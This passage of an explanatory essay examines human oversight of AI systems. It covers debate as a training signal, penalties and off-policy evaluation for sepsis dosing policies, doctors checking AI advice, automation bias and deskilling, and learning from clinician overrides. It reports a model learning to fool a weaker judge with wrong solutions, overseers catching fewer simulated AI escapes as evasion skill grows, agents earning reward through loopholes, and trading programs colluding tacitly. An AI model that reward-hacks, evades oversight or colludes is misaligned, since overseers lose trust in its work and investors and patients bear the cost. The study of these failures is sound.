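Engels and colleagues estimated how often such chains would succeed in their own games at a gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for hidden faults in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. These figures aren't forecasts for human overseers, because all the players were AI models, the escape was role-play, and many of the code faults would have been obvious to a person. But under the formula, each 400 points that systems gain in evasion divides the odds of catching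 them by ten, so an overseer whose skill stayed fixed would catch them less and less often if they kept improving.

### Questions with no answer key

Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak.

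The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

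Kenton and colleagues used mathematics because they could check the known answers to tell when the model was fooling the judge. They note that a developer with such answers can simply use them as the reward. Debate is meant for tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research or decisions that weigh one value against another. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

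The experiments with human judges also needed answer keys, so they used questions whose answers were already known. On such questions, a debater can often point to a fact that settles the answer. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but gave less consistent results when everyone had the same information.

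People often have to make medical decisions without an agreed answer. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts scored AI-written work on a lung cancer research task. Their scores for the same work differed by more than the average difference between the two kinds of AI system being tested. The scoring form or a lack of training for the experts may partly explain this. But if experts can't agree on which work is better, nobody can measure whether AI help has improved their judgement.

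In finance, every trade eventually produces a profit or a loss, but luck can hide the quality of the decision for years. If a strategy picks the right direction 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 independent trades to distinguish it from coin-tossing with reasonable confidence. That is ten years at one trade per trading day, and the market may have changed by then. Someone who has to approve the strategy this year must rely largely on whether the reasoning behind it sounds right.

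## Penalties for unsafe doses in a sepsis treatment system

Doctors often can't tell whether they gave the right dose even after they know what happened to the patient. In sepsis, an infection sets off a reaction that damages the patient's organs, and blood pressure can fall so low that the organs get too little blood. Doctors raise blood pressure with fluids through a drip and with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either does harm, and doctors disagree about the right balance. Several research groups have tried to learn that balance from the records of past patients. One group then used penalties to steer its system away from doses that looked dangerous.

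### How the AI Clinician learned to dose

That system was the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and their partners published in 2018. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe it as a proof of concept that recommends doses in broad bands for each four-hour window. The state is the patient's condition in that window, based on 48 items in the electronic record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The developers grouped similar conditions into clusters, and the system treats all patients in a cluster alike. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five bands each, giving the agent 25 possible actions.

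The agent receives a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. It has no target for blood pressure, so it can favor whatever doses are associated with survival in the records.

The agent learns entirely from records of past decisions, estimating which dose led to the best results in each cluster. The doctors needn't have chosen well, as long as they gave different doses to similar patients. On average, the learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In the records of 128 other US hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%.

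### Four hazards and a 30-point penalty

A reward based on survival contains no direct information about which doses doctors consider dangerous. To add some, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, worked with clinicians over several rounds to define four situations in which a patient's dose was probably far too low or far too high. The team, which included several of the system's developers, didn't try to define the right dose because experts don't agree on it.

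| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dose | How often doctors chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest band of vasopressor (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure 55 or below, venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
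| D | Blood pressure 75 or above, venous pressure 15 or above, over 10 litres of fluid already retained | Highest band of fluid (over 240 ml an hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury. Doctors have traditionally aimed for at least 65. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

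The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four definitions, then retrained the system with Q-learning. They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was necessary and sufficient to change the policy. Survival and death are 200 points apart on the original scale, so the penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival.

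| Who chose the dose | Unsafe choices | Share of 984,269 decision points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| AI Clinician with the penalty | 18,929 | 1.92% |

(The doctors' choices in the first table add up to more than 21,489, presumably because one decision can match two definitions.)

Festor and colleagues correctly report that the modified system was 12% less likely than doctors to make an unsafe choice, but more than half of that difference existed before the penalty was added. The original system made 20,079 unsafe choices, 1,410 fewer than the doctors. The penalty removed another 1,150, about 6% of the original system's total.

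If the retrained system still used the clusters, they are a likely reason that such a large penalty didn't have more effect. The agent picks one dose for a whole cluster, so if only one in ten of its records has a pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment is 3 points instead of 30.

A short program could remove all of these choices without any training, because the hazards depend only on recorded numbers. It would check each recommendation and block the unsafe ones, as the Blocker did in the Atari games. Whether patients would benefit depends on whether the four definitions identify real mistakes.

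### Mistakes, or reasons missing from the record

Most of the doctors' unsafe choices fell under Hazard A, and they made this kind of choice more than half the time when they had the opportunity. These choices were probably not all lapses.

Festor and colleagues found that patients whom doctors left untreated under hazard A tended to have less organ failure and less lactate in the blood, a sign that their tissues were getting enough oxygen. The doctors may have decided to tolerate low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Hazard B looks more like a mistake. It was more common in sicker patients, who may have needed a high dose earlier and stayed on it because nobody reduced it. But doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example after bleeding around the brain.

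Patients near the end of life cause a different problem. The researchers tried to exclude anyone whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but acknowledge that some remained, and that these patients inflated the count of unsafe decisions and distorted what the agent learned. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines this problem. Guidelines tell doctors to increase vasopressors as shock gets worse, but doctors stop them when a patient moves to comfort care, and the records don't label which patients have done so. An agent that imitates the records can therefore learn to withdraw vasopressors from someone who is deteriorating. Testing how closely the agent matches the recorded doses won't reveal this fault, because those doses include the comfort-care withdrawals.

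In the AI Clinician's data, leaving low blood pressure untreated looks safe among patients who were fairly well and deadly among patients who were dying. The penalty adds the same 30 points to both groups. After retraining, the system recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which is an improvement only if the patients concerned needed them.

In the earlier penalty example, f was the chance of penalising honest work. Here f is the chance that the rule flags a justified decision. Nobody knows how large it is, but doctors could estimate it by reading the full notes behind a sample of flagged decisions.

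Habli and colleagues also point out that some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system may recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor can see already has too much. The system also ignores the patient's earlier states, and could suggest abrupt changes in vasopressor dose that go against normal practice.

The penalty can still be useful despite these objections. Festor and colleagues argue that some decisions are dangerous enough that a system has to learn explicitly to avoid them, and a doctor with a reason to do otherwise can still overrule the advice. But the 6% measures how well the system follows the four rules, and no patient received its doses.

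### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made by someone else to estimate how well a new policy would do. Festor and colleagues used it to estimate an average return of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the modified one and 0 for the doctors.

The scores of 99.5 and 90 come from different rewards, so the drop doesn't show that the penalty caused more deaths. The second reward subtracts 30 points for every unsafe choice. If one patient in three had one such choice, the average would fall by 10 points without any extra deaths. The researchers make this point too. The study concludes that safety improved without a substantial loss of performance, but the figures can't show that the penalty was harmless either. To find out, someone would have to score both policies by survival alone.

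The estimates are also hard to believe. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that one patient in 400 died, and a value of 0 would mean that half died. In fact, about 20% of patients like these die within 90 days.

To see how such estimates can go wrong, consider the usual method, weighted importance sampling. Every patient's record gets a weight,

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

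Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose, and b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns, so records that resemble what the new policy would have done count for more.

If the policy always recommends one dose and doctors gave that dose half the time, each matching step doubles a record's weight and one mismatch reduces it to zero. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps, so only one record in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, would match at every step, and most hospital databases wouldn't contain such a record.

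Researchers measure this problem with the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is 500 if 500 patients have equal weight, and 1 if one patient has all the weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports almost the latter for a learned sepsis policy. One patient out of 500 had a weight of 499.9, so a weighted estimate would depend on what happened to that person. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs for stroke, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the actual number. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10%.

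*Doubly robust* estimation can make the estimates steadier by combining the weights with a learned model of how patients are likely to do. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) applies it to sepsis. The model fills the gaps where few records match, so the result depends partly on its predictions. The stroke study compared a doubly robust estimate with one from a learned model alone. They differed by 0.055, more than the permitted 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for *confounding*, the difference fell to 0.007. Confounding means that something other than the treatment, such as how ill the patient was, influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

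Agreement between two estimates is reassuring, but both can share the same error. The weights correct for how often doctors chose a dose in a given recorded state. If the choice also depended on something unrecorded, such as a family's wish to stop treatment, adding more patients will not remove the resulting bias.

The results also depend on choices that have little to do with medicine. *Position* (2024), a critique of the whole field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of methods changed with the reward and the measure of success, and random dosing sometimes beat the trained policies. Sun found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that steps of one or two hours gave better and more stable policies than the usual four. But shorter steps make weighting harder, because covering three days then means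 multiplying up to 72 ratios.

### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

The hazard penalties correct a survival reward at a few points. A broader approach is to learn what doctors regard as a good course of treatment. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, did this using the discharge summaries that doctors already write. A language model used each summary to score the patient's stay from 1 (a rapid and possibly preventable death) to 5 (a good recovery). It also rated, from 0 to 1, how much information the summary contained about the treatment of sepsis.

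The researchers then compared patients in pairs and fitted a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, as in the insulin test. A pair counts for more when its scores are further apart and its summaries are more informative. For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 2 and informativeness ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, while a pair with scores of 4 and 3 and two ratings of 0.5 has a weight of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

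This method avoids the cost that prevented doctors from taking part in the insulin test. Three clinicians scored 150 summaries to check the language model, which agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.910 compared with 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). The final data covered 25,370 stays.

Patients were less likely to die when doctors' doses had been close to the new policy's. This link was about as strong as for a policy trained on survival alone, but closeness to the new policy's doses was more strongly linked to recovery, measured for instance by days without organ support. The same pattern appeared more weakly in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

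This comparison favours any policy that recommends light treatment, because the patients whose treatment differed most from such a policy were those treated most heavily, and doctors treat most heavily when patients are very ill. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for whether they got worse later. They present their findings as associations, not effects. They also declined to compare off-policy values across rewards, for the same reason that 99.5 and 90 aren't comparable.

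### Rewarding changes in the patient's condition

A discharge summary is written with hindsight, and a score based on it can give credit to poor decisions that a strong patient survived. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that the reward should depend only on what doctors could know at the time. In their method, a language model picks the most important measurements, clinicians check its choice, and the model writes a formula Φ that scores the patient's health. The reward for each step is

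γΦ(next condition) − Φ(present condition) − λ × (cost of the treatment).

The system's designers avoid simple bonuses, such as a point whenever blood pressure is between 70 and 80. An agent could earn that bonus by raising the pressure with drugs, or by keeping a patient stable without helping them recover.

The first two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, but they replace the survival reward instead of adding to it, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The intermediate health scores still cancel over a whole stay, so treatment can change the total reward only through the final score and the total penalty.

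That undermines Xu and colleagues' claim that shrinking the health scores over time forces the agent to stabilise patients early. Within a stay of fixed length, the agent earns the same total whether a patient improves on the first day or the last, apart from deductions for treatment. The shrinking favours stays that end sooner. In long stays, it also makes the final score matter less relative to the deductions for drugs, which could encourage undertreatment.

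To compare policies fairly, the researchers scored them all with a common reward. In 7,501 patients with sepsis, their best version scored −12.4 and the doctors −54.5. A policy trained on survival alone scored −45.3, and one trained on a standard organ-failure score reached −13.1. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding changes in the patient's condition, and the more elaborate design added little. The common reward also came from a language model, so it may simply favour care that language models describe as good.

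### When to start vasopressin

Most patients in septic shock first receive norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and doctors may later add a second one, vasopressin. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on data from 3,608 patients to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the policy on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

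The agent would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions matched the agent's, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on an intensive care website, lists the points that made up the reward:

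| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower organ-failure score within six hours | +3 |
| Lower lactate within six hours | +1 |
| Blood pressure back to 65 within four hours | +1 |
| Less norepinephrine within four hours | +1 |

The review questions these weights. Leaving aside the other points, the agent earns 24 for a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours, and the same for one who dies there after 44 hours. The last two rows may contain another loophole. Vasopressin has some of the same effects as norepinephrine, so starting it can raise blood pressure and let doctors reduce the other drug. The agent may earn points for swapping drugs whether or not the patient is recovering, which could partly explain why it recommended vasopressin for nearly everyone.

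The link with survival also lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. The Bottom Line adds that the training method did not penalise the agent for choosing actions that no doctor had taken in that situation. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin did not find a significant reduction in deaths, but they didn't test this timing rule.

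### What a randomised trial can settle

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it assigns treatments by chance rather than by a doctor's judgement. No randomised trial appears to have tested any of these learned policies. Kalimouttou and colleagues say one is needed before anyone uses their rule at the bedside. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a prospective study of the AI Clinician, but the study is observational and has an estimated 15 participants.

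However, a trial has tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either less fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. In the first 24 hours, the early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid, and 86.5% of them received vasopressors, compared with 67.6% of the other group. Yet patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital.

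According to Critical Care Reviews, 16.4% of the early-vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group died within 90 days. The margin of error runs from about 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients with early vasopressors to about 8 more. Fluid on the lungs was reported in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the fluids group, but the doctors who reported it knew which treatment each patient had received. More patients in the early-vasopressor group went to intensive care.

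The AI Clinician's estimated benefit was much larger than anything in that range. In the records from 128 hospitals, its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. Survival and death were 200 points apart, so the gap corresponds to roughly 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The trial makes it doubtful that giving everyone less fluid and earlier vasopressors could produce such a gain.

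The trial compared two fixed strategies, so it can't rule out a benefit from tailoring doses to each patient, giving some more fluid and others less, as the AI Clinician is meant to do. Its patients also differed from those the AI Clinician learned from. They had received one or two litres of fluid before joining, and their assigned treatment lasted at most a day, whereas the AI Clinician learned from up to three days of intensive care.

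Only a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the system's advice could measure that benefit. If a learned policy lowered the death rate from 16.4% to 14.4%, a trial would need about 10,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ARISE FLUIDS trial took four years to recruit its 1,000 patients at 51 hospitals.

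## Doctors as the last check on an AI recommendation

After retraining with a penalty for unsafe doses, the AI Clinician still recommended one at about 1 in 50 decision points. In real use, a doctor would have to notice and refuse those doses. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would do so by sending 38 intensive care doctors on a simulated ward round, described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

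### Stopping a dangerous dose

The mock ward had a mannequin that doctors could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, then saw an AI system's recommended doses and could revise their own. They could also ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This differs from asking whether they agreed with the doses, because a doctor can dislike a dose without thinking it dangerous.

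Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe.

| Doctor's response | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for senior help after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Either of these | 92% | Between 36% and 65% |

The study's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes requests for help. The range in the last row follows from the other two figures for safe advice. Doctors also wanted help in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice, so many of the requests had little to do with the AI.

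Doctors would have let about 13 of the unsafe doses through, including six without asking anyone. Doctors with less than five years' experience asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for more experienced doctors. A hospital that relies on second opinions therefore needs a senior colleague available to give them.

Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the doctors. Their eyes rested on the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. But they paid no more attention to the AI's explanations, and they didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more than usual. They apparently recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, without investigating further. If so, on-screen explanations do little to protect patients from this kind of error.

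A recommended dose could influence doctors even when they refused it. Festor and colleagues measured how far doctors moved from their first choice towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors ended up accepting a dose they had first wanted to stop.

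The doctors' task was easier than it would be on a real ward. The researchers invented the advice, and one recommendation in three was unsafe. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have raised the stopping rate. Nobody hurried the doctors, and they knew that the system hadn't been tested on current patients. They also had to say after every recommendation whether they would stop it, a reminder that a busy doctor wouldn't get.

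### Most stops fall on safe advice

Suppose a hospital system makes 1,000 recommendations, 2% of them unsafe, and doctors respond as they did in the simulation.

| Advice | Number | Stopped | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Safe | 980 | 284 | 696 |

About 94% of the stops block safe advice. This may do patients little harm, because they get the dose the doctor would have chosen anyway, but it matters if the system learns from the stops.

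A designer might deduct 10 points from the agent's reward for every stop. Nearly all the penalties would then be mistakes, but they could still work because the agent's incentive depends on the average penalty for each kind of advice. That average is 8.3 points for unsafe advice and 2.9 for safe advice. In the earlier example, where a shortcut earns 10 points and honest work earns 6, penalties from about 7.4 to 20.7 points per stop would work at these stopping rates. The rarity of unsafe advice does not affect that range.

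The problem is more serious if doctors have a common reason for stopping safe advice. The doctors in the simulation chose widely differing doses for the same patient, and a dose is more likely to look dangerous to a doctor who would usually give a very different one. Suppose a quarter of the safe recommendations depart from usual practice, and doctors stop 80% of those and 12% of the rest. They still stop 29% of safe advice overall. But unusual safe advice now loses the agent 8 points on average, almost as many as unsafe advice, while conventional safe advice loses it 1.2. The agent learns to recommend whatever doctors would have done without it, even though the AI Clinician was meant to improve on usual care. A larger penalty strengthens this effect.

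Someone could review the stops and penalise the AI only for the justified ones, but that takes labour. The Pong Blocker needed 120 examples of a catastrophe. The hospital would need about 7,200 recommendations to collect 120 justified stops at these rates, and a reviewer would have to separate them from about 2,050 others.

### When the wrong answer looks plausible

In a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, according to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026).

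By the final stage the AI was always wrong, so physicians had to reject its advice to answer correctly. They disagreed with it more often than not, yet only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for keeping people's judgment independent of the AI. It didn't help, and in the final stage this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely gives no margin of error for the gap, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. The study also tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do.

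Deciding first can't explain why the intensive care doctors did better, because the group with the worst result also decided first. A more likely explanation is that the AI's errors were easier to recognise in the intensive care study. A wildly excessive dose of a vasopressor contradicts what every intensive care doctor knows, whereas even a competent doctor might misclassify a heart sound. The intensive care doctors could also check the advice against a chart, a monitor and a patient. In the last stage of the heart-sound test, the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw on the screen, so even the physicians' own evidence was confusing. Neither study varied how obvious the errors were, so this explanation remains untested.

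The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Experience therefore reduced this automation bias but did not remove it. Training in the use of AI may not remove it either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course, those who received faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately.

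An AI system can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers found 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI system that had missed them.

Doctors are often right to accept an AI's advice. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. A doctor who distrusted every suggestion would lose these benefits. But it is hard to know when to stop trusting the AI, and experience with patients doesn't always teach doctors this.

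### Why outcomes may not expose the error

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from results that contradicted an AI system. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels did not predict recovery, and in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.

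The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

Their own choices helped make the labels look right. With those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 14 of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would think the AI's labels were correct. To see that the drug worked equally well in both groups, the physician would have to compare recovery rates among treated patients only.

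In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels was a sensible way to start, since the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians had no reason to doubt the AI. But they argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug. The task was much simpler than real medicine, where doctors know the disease and have other information about the patient.

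Hospitals have missed failures of this kind. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, was running in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. It turned out to miss two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't see the overall pattern.

Someone who monitors thousands of decisions can see that pattern. Neely also suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the true catch rate is around 83%, about 54 planted errors would be enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. In a hospital, somebody would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

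### Weighting overrides by competence

If doctors sometimes accept bad advice and often reject good advice, a system that learns from their decisions needs a way to identify whose decisions to trust. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one. It treats each override as a comparison, like those in the insulin test, showing that the clinician preferred their own action to the system's in that situation. Unlike in the insulin test, the system also estimates how competent each clinician is.

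The probability that a clinician prefers action a′ to the recommendation r is

P = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

R is the value of an action, s is the patient's condition, and c is the organisation's circumstances, including how it gets paid. The function σ turns the difference in value into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The new variable is κ (kappa), the clinician's competence in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The higher κ is, the more closely the clinician's choices should follow the true values, and the more their overrides change the reward.

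In an example from Singh and colleagues, an AI system recommends a heart failure drug that guidelines support. Of 50 clinicians, 35 reject the advice and refer the patient to a cardiologist, because they have never started anyone on the drug and don't trust themselves to do it. A system that weighs every override equally counts the advice as bad and stops giving it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*.

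Lack of skill is one of five reasons for an override in the scheme. A clinician may also know something that isn't in the record, disagree with the recommendation, have no time, or have to follow a local protocol. Only genuine disagreement should directly change the reward. If the clinician lacks the skill, the system should keep the recommendation and offer help, such as a dosing schedule. Clinicians rarely state their reasons, so the system has to infer them from patterns.

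Whether the drug wins the weighted vote depends on the weighting's settings. For example, the 35 reluctant clinicians might each have a competence of 0.2 and the other 15 a competence of 0.9. With β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 1, the reluctant group's combined weight is 35 × 0.4 = 14 and the others' is 15 × 1.1 = 16.5, so the drug wins. If β₀ rises to 0.5 and β₁ stays at 1, the weights are 24.5 and 21, and the drug loses. With these competences, the 15 outweigh the 35 only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀.

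The formula also treats low competence as randomness. If the drug is the better choice, the formula predicts that even the least competent clinician will reject it at most half the time. Yet in the paper's own illustration, inexperienced nurse practitioners reject it 80% of the time. The formula has no term for this consistent reluctance to use the drug.

Estimating competence is also circular. The system rates clinicians by how well the current reward predicts their choices, then relearns the reward with more weight on those it rated highly. If the most influential clinicians share a bad habit, the system can adopt the habit and rate everyone else as incompetent. Singh and colleagues propose checking the result against what happened to patients, but that again requires working out from records whether a treatment caused an outcome. They also propose starting from credentials and years of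 experience. In the intensive care simulation, however, junior and senior doctors stopped unsafe doses at similar rates, so experience would have been little help in predicting who could catch them.

Acceptances need the same caution as overrides. If a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking about them, those acceptances provide almost no information, but the system counts each one as approval until it has data on many outcomes. And once the system has wrongly dropped a recommendation, clinicians have nothing to override, so the mistake can last indefinitely. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally reintroducing dropped recommendations as a test.

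The method has no published results from real patients. Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude developed it while running a system for chronic disease, and they say that validation is under way. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), they tested the weighting on simulated patients. For type 2 diabetes, it did 15 percentage points better on their measure of bringing the disease under control than either the simulated clinicians or a system that trusted everyone equally. A simulation like this can show that the method works when clinicians behave as the designers expect, but whether real clinicians behave that way is the main doubt.

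### The AI Clinician at a real bedside

Imperial College London planned to test the AI Clinician in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, according to the registry entry *AI Clinician XP2*. An earlier study, XP1, had shown the system's recommendations only to off-duty doctors, using batches of patient data. XP2 would enrol 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, to find out whether live use was feasible before a large randomised trial.

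The plan avoids some of the earlier difficulties by excluding patients whose treatment doctors have decided to limit, the group that distorted the records the system learned from. But it includes only experienced doctors, so it wouldn't show how juniors respond to the advice.

It is unclear whether the study ever began. Imperial College London registered it with a start date of 28 February 2023 and planned to finish it that June. The entry was last updated on that same February date, and one registry database lists the study's status as unknown. A copy of the entry from 2026 still reads "Not yet enrolling".

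### Losing the skill to check

A doctor's ability to catch an AI system's errors depends partly on being able to do the task without it. The first direct evidence that this skill might fade came from Poland in 2025. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

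That is a large drop in a short time, but the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

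| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Individually, six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than at the start, five found more and two stayed about the same.

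The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers checked their work without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors at a hospital that uses AI every day would still be least skilled when they had to check it.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a real loss either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

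## Trading programs that learn to collude

The intensive care doctors caught most of the unsafe doses because each one looked wrong by itself, but trading programs can do harm through orders that all look sensible. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, trained trading programs in a simulated market and found that they learned to hold back their orders, as members of a cartel would, which raised their profits at other investors' expense. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had designed them to cooperate. Each was rewarded only for its own trading profit.

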